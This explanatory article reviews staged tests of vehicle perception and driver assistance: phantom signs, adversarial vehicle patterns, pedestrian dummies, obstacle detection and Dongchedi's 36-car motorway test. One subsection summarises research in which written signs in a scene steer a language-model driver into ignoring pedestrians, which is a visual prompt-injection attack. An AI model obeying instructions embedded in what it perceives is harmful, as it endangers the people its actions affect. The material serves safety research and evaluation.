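Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. Commercial systems commonly store a detected sign and its position until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system might detect it, while an attack that plants a false sign has to succeed only once. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments, it hides a real sign with probability *p*ⁿ and plants a false one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For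 *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 10, these probabilities are about 0.1% and 99.9%.

| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden | False sign registers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost always |
| 99% | 90% | Almost always |

In practice the moments are not independent, because an attack that works in one frame will often work in the next. But the memory still makes it easier to plant a false sign than to hide a real one. Some hiding attacks had published success rates of about 50 to 90 per cent, but these rates fell to 6.6 per cent or less when Wang and colleagues took the memory into account.

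This makes false alarms a greater concern, although the tests on commercial cars covered only hiding signs and did not measure how often a false sign would register. The effect on driving also varies, because many cars only display the signs they read. In those cars, a false speed limit would mislead the driver without activating the brakes.

### Patterned vehicles and distorted pictures

A printed pattern may cause braking without imitating any object. In tests by Ju and colleagues, for example, research detectors misplaced patterned cars so that they appeared to be cutting in. To test whether this would affect the driving, the researchers fed the false positions into two sets of research software for tracking, prediction and planning. They counted an attack as a success if the planner braked at 3 metres per second squared or more. Braking at 3 feels hard to a passenger, but it is less than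 half as strong as an emergency stop at 7.

The pattern triggered hard braking 55.3 per cent of the time with one set of software and 62.2 per cent with the other, on scenes the researchers had not used to design it. The abstract gives a success rate of up to 87.5 per cent, but this comes from seven successes in only eight scenes with vans. The researchers had designed the pattern on those same scenes, so that figure does not predict how it would perform on new ones.

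These experiments used recorded drives from a dataset called nuScenes, so no real car braked. The researchers sorted the test scenes by whether the vehicle was travelling in the same direction or the opposite one, so the results do not show how well a parked vehicle would work, although the abstract suggests that one could make passing cars brake hard.

The pattern's effect also depended heavily on the detector. By the last frame, it displaced the vehicle by 0.43 to 0.68 metres with the detector it was designed for, but by at most 0.13 metres with any other. An attacker who did not know which detector a car used would probably achieve little.

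*PHANTOM* (2025) used the CARLA simulator to test pictures drawn in distorted perspective so that they look right only from a particular viewpoint. In sunny and cloudy weather, the pictures made an object detector misclassify what it detected in every frame at a distance of 7 to 8 metres. The researchers tested speeds from 20 to 50 mph and describe this distance as a "point of no return" for the car.

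The short distance may also limit the danger. At 50 mph a car covers 8 metres in 0.36 seconds, but the Tesla of 2020 needed 0.416 seconds to detect a flashed sign reliably. A system with a similar delay might pass the picture before it reacted. At 20 mph it would have 0.9 seconds, which is long enough to begin braking. The success rate counts misclassified frames, so it does not show how often a car would brake.

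### Written signs and language-model drivers

In some research systems, a language model that can interpret images chooses what the vehicle does. DriveLM, for example, answers a series of questions about the scene, such as whether there is a pedestrian, before deciding how to drive. Such a system may treat words in the scene as instructions.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University tested whether adding written signs to a scene could change a driving model's decision. They used a search to find wordings and designs that did. The attack succeeded up to 81.8 per cent of the time against DriveLM in simulation, and at least 87 per cent of the time in experiments with a real robotic vehicle, which was not a production car.

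Displaying a command was not always enough. In one scene with a sign reading "Proceed", the output of DriveLM, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, was still the correct decision to stop for pedestrians. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the output changed to driving on. This error is more dangerous than braking for a phantom, because the car fails to stop for real people.

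Depth sensors are little help against such a sign because it is a solid object. A filter like GhostBusters might not detect anything unusual about its light or surface either. The driving system has to work out whether the words apply to traffic, as a human driver does when passing a protester's placard that says "stop".

The results apply only to vehicles in which a language model influences the driving. Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker could query the model and knew the standing instructions its developer had given it, but did not know its internal workings. Keeping those instructions secret might make an attack harder, but the researchers point out that such instructions often appear in product documentation or leak in other ways.

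## Dummy pedestrians

A car should brake for a dummy pedestrian, unlike a projected one. Dummy tests are the most standardised of the staged tests. Safety organisations use them to rate new cars, the US government has written them into a regulation, and companies and campaigners run their own versions. Most dummy tests assess automatic emergency braking (AEB) while a human drives, so their results are weak evidence about Tesla's FSD or a driverless taxi.

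### What a dummy has to imitate

A dummy is a fair substitute only if each of the car's sensors responds to it as it would to a person. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the US regulation on automatic emergency braking incorporates ISO 19206-2, a 2018 international standard that sets requirements for pedestrian dummies. CustomsMobile, which republishes US regulations, gives the official definition of the adult dummy as a device that simulates an adult pedestrian's appearance and radar cross-section.

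Radar cross-section measures how strongly an object reflects radar, and a person's is much smaller than a car's. Engineers express it as an area *σ* in square metres and usually convert it to decibels, as 10 log₁₀ *σ*, so one square metre is 0 decibels and a tenth of a square metre is −10 decibels.

*Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation* (Rossman, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes an adult and a child dummy that the manufacturer designed to meet the ISO standard. Both have motors that can swing their legs from the hip, and adjustable shrouds around the feet that make them appear to touch the ground. The shrouds may be important for cameras, because van Dijk and de Croon found that a depth network could overlook an object with no dark edge where it met the road.

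Moving legs help a camera system that has learned how people walk. They also affect radar, because each leg moves at a different speed from the body. Radar measures speed only towards or away from the sensor, so this effect is strong when a pedestrian walks along the road and weak when they cross at a right angle.

Lidar uses near-infrared light, so the dummy's clothes and skin have to reflect that light about as well as a person's, whatever their visible colour. A thermal camera detects body heat. An ordinary dummy is no warmer than the air around it, so a fair test of such a camera needs a heated dummy.

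Even good dummies are not perfectly consistent radar targets. On several days, Rossman and colleagues drove a robotic cart carrying two car radars towards the new dummies, which stood still. The strength of the dummies' reflections varied moderately between sessions, while metal reference reflectors gave steady readings, so the variation came from the dummies and not the equipment. The adult dummy's reflections varied most when it faced towards or away from the radar and less when it stood side-on. The child dummy's varied in every position. A dummy crossing the road is side-on to the car, so this problem should affect adult crossing tests less than tests in which the adult dummy stands or walks along the lane.

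A shop mannequin may be harder to detect than a person. Its hard plastic shell reflects less radar than a human body, which is mostly water, and its legs don't move when someone pulls it across the road. But a metal stand under it could reflect radar strongly and make it easier to detect. A cardboard figure may look right to a camera from the front, but it reflects little radar and is almost invisible edge-on. If a car stops for either dummy, that is better evidence of how it would respond to a person than if it hits one, provided it did not respond to the stand.

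### A run on the test track

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, runs one of the main pedestrian test programmes. In one daytime test, a child dummy enters the road from behind parked cars.

A driver drives the test car at a steady 25 mph. The dummy starts out of sight on a low moving platform. As the car approaches, the platform sets off at about 5 km/h, timed so that the middle of the car's front will hit the dummy unless the car slows down. The driver does not brake, and the run ends when the car stops or hits the dummy. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, a camera, a GPS unit and other sensors record any warning and how much the car slows.

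The car has little time to stop. Suppose the parked cars are one metre to the side of the test car's path and the test car is 1.8 metres wide. The dummy then comes into view 1.9 metres from the middle of the car's path and takes 1.4 seconds to get there. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 15 metres in that time. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, it needs 14.5 metres to stop, so it just avoids the dummy. At an initial speed of 37 mph, the same car would hit the dummy at about 19 mph.

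A pedestrian who appears late is difficult for any sensor, since even lidar cannot detect a child hidden behind a van. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) also does not slow a car in advance for a child who might appear.

In the other IIHS scenes, an adult dummy crosses the road or stands near the edge of the lane, facing away from traffic. IIHS also runs these scenes at night, with low beams and again with high beams. Each car makes three runs at each speed in each scene and earns points based on its average reduction in speed. The crossing scenes count more because they represent the most common pedestrian crashes. In the 37 mph scene with the adult at the edge of the lane, a car also earns points for a warning at least 2.1 seconds before the predicted impact, when it is still about 35 metres away.

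An average speed reduction can hide how often a car hits the dummy and how fast it is going when it does. A car that stops completely on two runs and doesn't brake on the third has an average reduction of 67 per cent, but its one collision is at a speed that could kill a pedestrian. A car that slows from 25 mph to 8 mph on every run has about the same average and hits the dummy each time, but at a speed that most people would survive.

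### The US standard and its deadline

The US standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, requires the car to warn the driver and then brake in time to avoid any contact with the dummy, according to the text published by eCFR. The pedestrian scenes include an adult or child crossing the road and a person standing in the car's path, according to 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*. The company, which makes the dummies Rossman and colleagues measured, says the standard covers higher speeds than the European tests.

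For the tests in the dark, the light on the track must not exceed 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. The car has to pass with low beams and separately with high beams. The road is dry and nearly level, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain or fog, so a car could meet the standard and still hit the dummies in Mark Rober's fog and rain scenes.

Carmakers are not allowed to give drivers a way to switch AEB off, with a few exceptions such as police vehicles. This makes false alarms more of a problem, because a driver whose car keeps braking for nothing will have to put up with it.

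NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024. Carmakers asked it to reconsider, and in November 2024 it made small changes, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). One change corrected an error in the scene where a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* also reports that the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, went to court in January 2025, and that the court put the case on hold the next month.

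On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking (AEB) mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. The public can still comment on the proposal, and the 2029 deadline applies until NHTSA adopts a new one, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final. NHTSA had also planned to add pedestrian AEB to its consumer ratings for 2026 models but postponed this by a year, according to the Federal Register (2025).

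The dispute is about whether carmakers can meet the standard. The trade group called the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a machine translation of a Reuters report. NHTSA now also doubts that carmakers can comply by 2029, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

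NHTSA had earlier tested five production cars to find out whether the pedestrian requirements were achievable. The 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid passed every pedestrian test at the highest required speed, according to Automotive Testing Technology International, while each of the other four failed at least one night test with low beams. The Corolla's result shows that a car already on sale could meet the pedestrian requirements. But the Corolla was the smallest and lightest of the five, so its result is weaker evidence about large, heavy vehicles. The result is also not evidence against the carmakers' complaint about a different requirement, that a car must be able to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph.

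### Darkness and clothing

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) had also performed poorly in darkness several years earlier. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) published tests of four mid-size saloons, including a Tesla Model 3. At 20 mph in daylight, the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road on 40 per cent of runs, and hit a child dummy that came out from between parked cars on 89 per cent of runs. At 30 mph the systems were mostly ineffective, and at night none of them responded to the adult dummy.

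IIHS later examined whether street lighting or more visible clothing would help. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 25 mph towards an adult dummy on a pedestrian crossing. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit, or lit to 10 lux or to 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends.

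The Honda hit the dummy on 84 per cent of its runs, the Mazda on 88 per cent and the Subaru on 2 per cent, or one run in 53. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each condition. The table shows the results for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams.

| Car and street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
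|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy with reflective strips. The strips clearly worsened the Mazda's response, because it slowed for every other outfit. Without street lighting, the Honda did not slow for any outfit, so only its results at lit crossings are evidence against the strips. The jacket had opposite effects on the two cars. The Honda never slowed for it, whereas the Mazda slowed more for it than for black clothes, except at 20 lux.

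Reflective strips help human drivers because the moving pattern looks like a person walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the AEB systems may instead have registered the strips as disconnected pieces, though they could not confirm this. Road workers usually wear such strips on bright orange or yellow, not black, so the systems might do better with real work clothes, but the study did not test this.

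The study had a controlled design but a small sample. Kidd and Spivey made at most three runs for each combination of crossing direction, lighting and clothing, and did not use statistical tests. The zeros for the strips are convincing because they recur at every light level in two cars. Smaller differences could be due to chance. For example, the Honda slowed less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10, which is hard to explain as a real effect.

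The Subaru probably slowed by only about 10 per cent before its only collision, which happened with reflective strips at 10 lux. IIHS writes that the car slowed by more than 80 per cent on that run, but 82 per cent is the average for all the runs in that condition, and the others were complete stops. The testers normally ended a condition after two successful runs, so the total of 53 runs implies that this condition had five. Four complete stops and one slowdown of 10 per cent would average 82 per cent.

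The Forester uses two cameras and no forward radar, while the Honda and the Mazda each have a camera and radar. Good results did not require a second type of sensor in addition to cameras, which was also true of the newer Teslas that Kyle Paul tested at the painted wall.

The results also raise doubts about the standard dummy, which wears a black shirt and blue trousers in the usual IIHS test. The Honda had earned "advanced", the second-best rating, in the IIHS night test, but did not slow for a dummy in a reflective jacket. Kidd and Spivey warn that using the same dummy every time may encourage carmakers to design systems that recognise it well and other pedestrians less well. They recommend varying the dummy's clothing.

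In NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models, automatic emergency braking still did not consistently avoid contact in low light or at high speed. The agency's announcement includes no figures.

Teledyne FLIR, which sells thermal cameras, reported a better result for its own product in tests it ran with VSI Labs, a testing company, using heated dummies. According to its *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*, a system with a thermal camera passed all the night tests, while none of the 2024 production vehicles did. The result is plausible because thermal cameras do not depend on headlights, but the company had an interest in it. Two versions of the report also differ on the daytime tests. In one, a single production vehicle passed them all, while in the other, the production vehicles generally did.

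### Luminar's demonstrations

Luminar, the lidar company that supplied Rober's Lexus, had been running dummy tests against Teslas for years. It staged them at CES, the annual technology show in Las Vegas, to promote its product.

At the 2022 show, Luminar put its lidar on the roof of a Lexus RX. *This Tesla Model Y Dummy Crash Shows Exactly Why LIDAR Matters* (Stumpf, 2022) describes two scenes. In the first, the Lexus drove around an inflatable car that hid a child dummy crossing the road, and stopped before reaching the dummy. In the second, the Lexus and a Tesla Model Y each drove towards a child dummy standing in the lane, and the Lexus stopped but the Tesla hit the dummy. The demonstration was of automatic emergency braking (AEB), not Autopilot or FSD.

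Jalopnik's *Watch Teslas And Audis And Other Cars Smack Into Fake Kids* describes videos in which cars other than Teslas, including an Audi, also hit dummies, some of them at night. This counts against the idea that Luminar had found a fault limited to Teslas or to cars that rely on cameras alone. Jalopnik called the tests interesting but not conclusive.

Neither article gives the number of runs or reports a reply from Tesla. A spectator at CES also could not check whether the drivers were pressing the accelerator. This matters because in many cars, including Teslas, AEB may not brake if the driver is accelerating hard, which the software treats as a sign that the driver is in control. US regulators avoid this problem in their tests with a stopped vehicle ahead by requiring the driver to release the accelerator within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on.

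In 2024 Luminar demonstrated emergency steering using a dummy that came out from behind a parked car. *Luminar demonstrates lidar-powered automatic emergency steering at CES 2024*, an eyewitness account in AutoMatters & More, reports that an SUV with Luminar's lidar swerved around the dummy, while a Tesla saloon and a Lexus SUV without the system each hit it. The writer was told that Luminar rarely used the Tesla because its collisions did so much damage to the dummy and the equipment.

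That demonstration compared manoeuvres as well as sensors. At higher speeds a car needs less distance to steer around an obstacle than to stop. Moving sideways by a distance *s* at a steady sideways acceleration *a* takes √(2*s*/*a*), so moving 2 metres at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.9 seconds. At 40 mph the car travels 16 metres in that time, but it would need 23 metres to stop by braking at 7 metres per second squared. A car that is allowed to swerve therefore has an advantage over one that only brakes, even if both detect the dummy at the same moment. But it needs an empty lane beside it, which the test track provided and a busy street might not.

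### The Dawn Project's child dummies

In August 2022 the Dawn Project, a campaign group that wants regulators to ban FSD, released a video in which Teslas, apparently using FSD, ran over child-sized dummies. It also launched a national television advertisement about the test. *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* (Hetzner, 2022) reported that the video had been viewed about a million times, but did not say how many test runs there were. The group's founder, Dan O'Dowd, owns Green Hills Software, which supplies the car industry, and critics accused him of acting for Tesla's rivals.

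Electrek argued that FSD had never been on, because FSD needs map data and the test took place on a closed course. The Dawn Project answered with a sworn statement that the driver had switched FSD on as the owner's manual instructs. Paul later used FSD on a closed course, so the location does not rule it out, although his software was newer. A recording of the car's screen throughout every run, or the car's log, would be better evidence than a statement from either side.

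Tesla's lawyers demanded that the group take the video down. They complained that the tests misrepresented Tesla's technology and ignored recognised testing by independent agencies. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, gave the Model Y its top rating of five stars in September 2022, after tests that included a child dummy stepping out from behind parked cars. But those tests covered automatic emergency braking, not Full Self-Driving.

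Some Tesla supporters tried to disprove the video by repeating the test with real children, and YouTube intervened. These tests were dangerous, and a few successful stops would have proved little about a different car, software version or road.

According to Hetzner, the group also said that millions of people would die every day if FSD drove without supervision, a claim that no dummy test could support. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide.

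The Dawn Project ran another test in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, shortly before Tesla started its robotaxi service there. A Model Y using FSD (Supervised) drove past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and hit a child dummy that came into the road. The group said this happened on all eight runs. The law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and a car that stopped would not have reached the dummy. Once the car had failed to stop, it may have had too little room to avoid the dummy. Waymo's school-bus recall concerned a related fault in a different system, so the problem also arises outside tests staged by Tesla's critics.

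### Which failures recur

Some failures appear in tests by organisations with nothing to sell, while others appear only in runs by companies or campaigners.

| Failure | Independent testers | Testers with an interest |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | AAA, IIHS, NHTSA | Luminar, Teledyne FLIR |
| Late appearance from behind cover | AAA | Luminar, Dawn Project |
| Higher speed | AAA, NHTSA | None |
| Reflective clothing | IIHS | None |
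| Child dummy standing in plain view by day | None | Luminar, Dawn Project |

The evidence is strongest for failures in the dark, because several organisations found them in different makes of car between 2019 and 2026. Failures when the dummy appears late or the car is travelling faster also have a physical explanation, because the car has less time or room to stop.

The evidence on reflective clothing comes from one study of three cars. The finding deserves attention because IIHS had no product to promote and published the full results. However, more cars would have to be tested to show how common the problem is.

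The reported failures to stop for a dummy in plain daylight are the least well established. In Rober's video, a Tesla on Autopilot stopped from 40 mph for a child dummy standing in the road. His test used different software from the 2022 tests, so it doesn't disprove them, but it means nobody should treat those crashes as typical of Teslas.

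## Unfamiliar objects placed in the road

Car software is trained to recognise people, so a pedestrian dummy is a familiar kind of object. But roads also have mattresses, pallets, animals and fallen cargo on them, and no set of training images includes everything that might turn up. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) cites a figure from 2004 of 25,000 crashes a year caused by road debris in the United States.

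### Why software can miss a sofa in plain view

An object detector learns from images in which people have drawn boxes around certain kinds of object, such as cars and cyclists. Training treats everything outside the boxes as background. If a sofa appears in those images without a box, training penalises the detector for reporting it, so the detector learns to ignore sofas. If the images contain no sofas, the detector may give a sofa a low score for every kind of object it was trained to detect, and the software usually discards low scores. In both cases the camera records the sofa clearly, but the planner receives no report of it.

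Many systems also use a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a category, such as road, car or building. Researchers often train these networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street images with 19 categories in its standard evaluation. A network trained this way has to assign the sofa's pixels to one of the 19, because it has no "none of these" option. Labeling the sofa "car" does little harm, since the planner will still avoid it, but if the network labels it "road", the planner may drive into it.

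*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) points out that these networks tend to be overconfident even about objects they have never encountered, such as the sofa.

### Scoring how unusual each region is

The simplest remedy uses whatever uncertainty the network does have. For each pixel, the network produces a raw score *z* for every kind of thing and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

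*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The anomaly score is one minus the highest of these probabilities. It is near zero when the network gives one kind a probability close to one, and higher when it gives several kinds similar probabilities.

Suppose a network knows only road, cars and people, and gives the following raw scores to four pixels (the numbers are invented).

| Pixel | Road | Car | Person | Highest probability | Anomaly score |
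|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary asphalt | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Red sofa | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| Edge of a parked car | 6 | 5.8 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.451 |
| Grey mattress | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.009 |

For the sofa, the exponentials are exp(2) = 7.39, exp(1.5) = 4.48 and exp(1) = 2.72, which sum to 14.59. The highest probability is therefore 7.39/14.59, or 0.506. If the software flags every pixel with a score above 0.3, it detects the sofa.

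It also wrongly flags the edge of the parked car, where the highest probability is low only because the pixel lies on the boundary between two classes the network was trained on. Using the highest raw score instead avoids this error. That score is 2 for the sofa and 6 for the edge, so a rule that flags anything below 4 would flag the sofa but not the edge.

Neither rule detects the grey mattress, which the network classifies as road with high confidence. Lowering the threshold enough to detect it would also flag a lot of ordinary asphalt.

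Chan and colleagues describe several other ways to produce an anomaly score. Some researchers train the network with extra images of unrelated objects, so it learns to be less confident about them. Others use a second network to redraw the scene and look for places where the new image differs from the original. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) applies this idea to the road surface. The software replaces a patch of the image with a continuation of the surrounding road, and a large change suggests the patch contained an obstacle.

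All these methods depend on the obstacle looking different from the road, so they are poorly suited to a painted wall.

### Detecting any obstacle by its shape

The method in *Lost and Found* does not need to recognise the obstacle, because it tests whether part of the scene is flat or upright. Pinggera and colleagues mounted two cameras 21 centimetres apart on a car. For each small patch of the image, their software fits one surface that lies roughly flat, like a road, and another that stands upright, like the side of a box. It then checks which surface better explains how the patch shifts between the left and right images. It reports an obstacle when

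ln *p*(image | upright) − ln *p*(image | flat) > ln *γ*,

where *γ* is a threshold. If the upright surface explains a patch 20 times as well as the flat one, the left side is ln 20, or 3.0. A threshold of 10 (ln 10 = 2.3) would report this patch, while a threshold of 100 (ln 100 = 4.6) would not, but the higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms.

The team reports detecting obstacles only 5 centimetres high from 20 metres away, with few false alarms. Their cameras have a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so an obstacle of that height is about 6 pixels tall in the image at that distance. If the cameras are 1.3 metres above the road, the obstacle's upright face shifts by 24.2 pixels between the two cameras' images, while the road just visible over its top shifts by 23.2. The method has to detect this one-pixel difference, which shrinks to about half a pixel at 40 metres.

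A car that detects an obstacle at 20 metres can stop in time from about 30 mph, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared. That distance is enough on many city streets but far too short on a motorway. Cars can detect larger objects from farther away, and can often drive safely over something 5 centimetres high.

Measuring shape also reduces false alarms from harmless flat objects. Pinggera and colleagues note that an earlier method flagged anything that didn't look like road, including these objects. Their own method can recognise that a thin board on the ground is flat. However, it needs visible texture to match between the two images, so it can't measure a smooth, plain surface. Lidar can measure shape without texture. A painted wall should be easier for the cameras than a plain one, because the printed picture supplies texture.

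### Estimating the free space directly

Software can also look for where the empty road ends, without first identifying an obstacle. It might start at the bottom of each column of the image and work upwards until it reaches something that is not road. On a flat road, the height of that point in the image gives its distance.

Pinggera and colleagues compared their method with Stixels, a method of this type that uses stereo distances to divide the scene into a ground surface and narrow upright segments. Occupancy prediction extends the same idea to boxes of space all around the car.

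This approach is more cautious by default, because the car treats a region as blocked unless the software has evidence that it is road. But shadows, puddles and patches of fresh asphalt may cause false alarms, and a network that learned from images alone might still mistake the grey mattress for road. The accuracy of the free-space estimate therefore depends on the quality of the colour, stereo or lidar evidence used.

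### How researchers stage lost cargo

Pinggera and colleagues also built the first public dataset devoted to lost cargo. They placed objects such as a pallet and a football on streets, then recorded video as a car approached. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the locations near Stuttgart included housing areas, car parks and industrial areas. The test recordings were made in different places from the training recordings and included nine objects that did not appear in training.

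Chan and colleagues found that the labels in these recordings treated children as anomalies but not other people, and that some labels were wrong. Many of the images were nearly identical because they were frames from the same few videos. They therefore used more varied scenes for RoadObstacle21, the obstacle track of their own benchmark, and had at least three people review each labelled image.

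| | Lost and Found (2016) | RoadObstacle21 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 112 stereo videos with 2,104 labelled frames | 327 separate images |
| Objects | 37 types, including pallets and balls | 31 types, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps |
| Conditions | Clear weather, varied light and road surfaces | Clear weather, snow and night |
| Answers to the test images | Public | Private |

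Developers submit their predictions to the organisers, who score them and publish a ranking. The organisers keep the answers private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a method to the test objects.

RoadObstacle21 tests for false alarms as well as missed obstacles. Patches of road that look different from the rest count as drivable, so a method loses marks for flagging them. False alarms matter because obstacles cover only 0.12 per cent of all pixels, while the drivable road covers 39 per cent. A method that found every obstacle pixel but also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the road would flag more than three false pixels for each correct one.

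Another drawback of counting pixels is that large objects dominate the result. If a nearby box covers 10,000 pixels and a distant one covers 100, a method that finds only the nearby box has found 99 per cent of the obstacle pixels but only half of the obstacles. Chan and colleagues therefore also score each object separately. For a fast car the distant box may matter more, because there is still time to avoid it.

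These datasets test perception, not driving. RoadObstacle21 also has another 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather, including snowstorms, which were left out of the experiments because they differed too much from the rest. Good scores are therefore weak evidence of how a car would perform in a blizzard. Even so, the two datasets have remained in use for years, and the July 2025 survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* uses them as its two examples for obstacle segmentation.

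### Dongchedi's tests of 36 cars

The largest staged test of complete cars took place in China. On 23 July 2025 Dongchedi, a car media outlet backed by TikTok's owner ByteDance, released videos of 36 models using driver assistance on a motorway. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) reported that Dongchedi had closed the motorway for several days and used other moving cars to make the scenes realistic. Using a real motorway was important because some carmakers allow certain features to work only on public roads.

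Few of the obstacles were unfamiliar objects as the datasets define them. Car software can recognize trucks and stationary cars, but it has less often encountered a truck parked partly in the lane at night or a car stopped across two lanes with its lights off.

| Motorway scene | Reported result |
|---|---|
| The car ahead swerves away and reveals a stopped car | A Xiaomi SU7 braked, paused, braked again and crashed |
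| Temporary roadworks block the lane | A Tesla Model X drove into the site |
| Roadworks at night, with a parked truck partly in the lane | 47% passed |
| An unlit car stands across two lanes at night | Many cars failed |
| A car joins the motorway and cuts across the lanes | A Tesla Model 3 passed |
| A dummy boar crosses the road | Only the Tesla Model X passed |

The 47 per cent figure is from Luo's *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (2025). ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that the cars passed 44 of 183 motorway runs overall, or 24 per cent. They did better in nine city scenes, where 26 models passed 103 of 233 runs, or 44 per cent. In one of these scenes, a child dummy ran into the road; 58 per cent of the cars stopped and about 11 did not.

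The figure of 216 crashes in Electrek's headline is 36 cars multiplied by six scenes, not a count of crashes. Some cars missed scenes because of damage, and Dongchedi ran only the best model of each brand in some of the harder scenes. There were 183 runs and 44 passes, so there were at most 139 crashes.

The two Teslas did best on the motorway, each passing five of the six scenes. ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) reports that the next best result was three passes, by cars from several leading Chinese brands, including NIO, XPeng and Li Auto, and that the Xiaomi SU7 Ultra passed one. Luo reports that 15 models passed none. TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025) lists XPeng's P7+ and a plug-in hybrid BYD Han among the least reliable cars.

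Each car had only one attempt at each scene. Electrek suspects that some systems performed unusually well or badly that day and that another test could reverse the results. Luck could easily explain small differences, such as the Aito M7 passing two scenes and the more expensive M8 passing one, but it is a poor explanation for the Teslas' lead. If every car had a 24 per cent chance of passing each scene, only about one car in 260 would pass five or more out of six, so two such results among 36 cars would be surprising.

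The Teslas relied on cameras, while some of the cars they beat also had lidar and radar. The Leapmotor C10, for example, has lidar but drove into the back of a truck at night. But none of the motorway scenes involved heavy rain or fog, so the test did not cover the conditions in which Mark Rober's camera-only Tesla failed to detect a dummy.

### Objections to the test conditions

Most objections to how Dongchedi controlled the test conditions came from bloggers and other commentators. ChinaEVHome reports complaints that the speed and following distance varied between models. Some critics suspected that people had interfered with the cars during certain runs, and Luo mentions claims that someone had blocked sensors. Others thought the scenes were too extreme to represent ordinary driving.

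Following distance, the subject of the complaint, could affect the results a great deal, especially when the car ahead swerves away. Suppose a test car is travelling at 100 km/h behind a 5-metre-long car that swerves away 30 metres before a stopped vehicle. If the test car is following 40 metres behind, it has 75 metres in which to stop. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 69 metres, so it passes the test. If it is following only 20 metres behind and responds the same way, it hits the stopped vehicle at about 50 km/h.

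A short following distance is a fault in the car if its software set the distance, but a flaw in the test if the tester set it differently for each model. Dongchedi's driver often remarked that the cars were following too closely, which suggests that the software was at least partly responsible. A table of the speed, gap and settings for every run would resolve the question.

Formal test protocols fix such conditions in advance. *IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving* (2026), from the Southeast Asian rating programme ASEAN NCAP, even specifies the curvature of the test road and how gradually a bend may begin. Fixed conditions make comparisons between cars fairer, but they also let carmakers prepare for the exact scenes in the test.

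Dongchedi replied that it had tested every car under standard conditions and that the results applied only to the scenes it had staged. It said it had not intended to rank the brands, but viewers were always likely to treat a table of passes as a ranking. KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests* reports that the company also accused people of misusing the videos to spread false claims.

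None of the carmakers' statements that Luo reports challenged the test conditions. The Huawei-backed group that includes Aito declined to comment on the results. Elon Musk celebrated Tesla's top place, while Tesla's vice-president in China, Grace Tao, said that rankings were not the focus. Shao Mingfeng of Voyah, a brand that had not taken part, said the test had exposed an industry-wide weakness in recognising unusual obstacles and called for mandatory safety standards.

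The authorities did not dispute the results either. On the day the videos came out, Wang Qiang, who heads traffic administration at China's Ministry of Public Security, said that every "intelligent driving" system on sale in the country was still driver assistance and that drivers remained responsible. Dongchedi reached the same conclusion in its video. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, presented the test as a joint project with Dongchedi but later removed its own name from the post.
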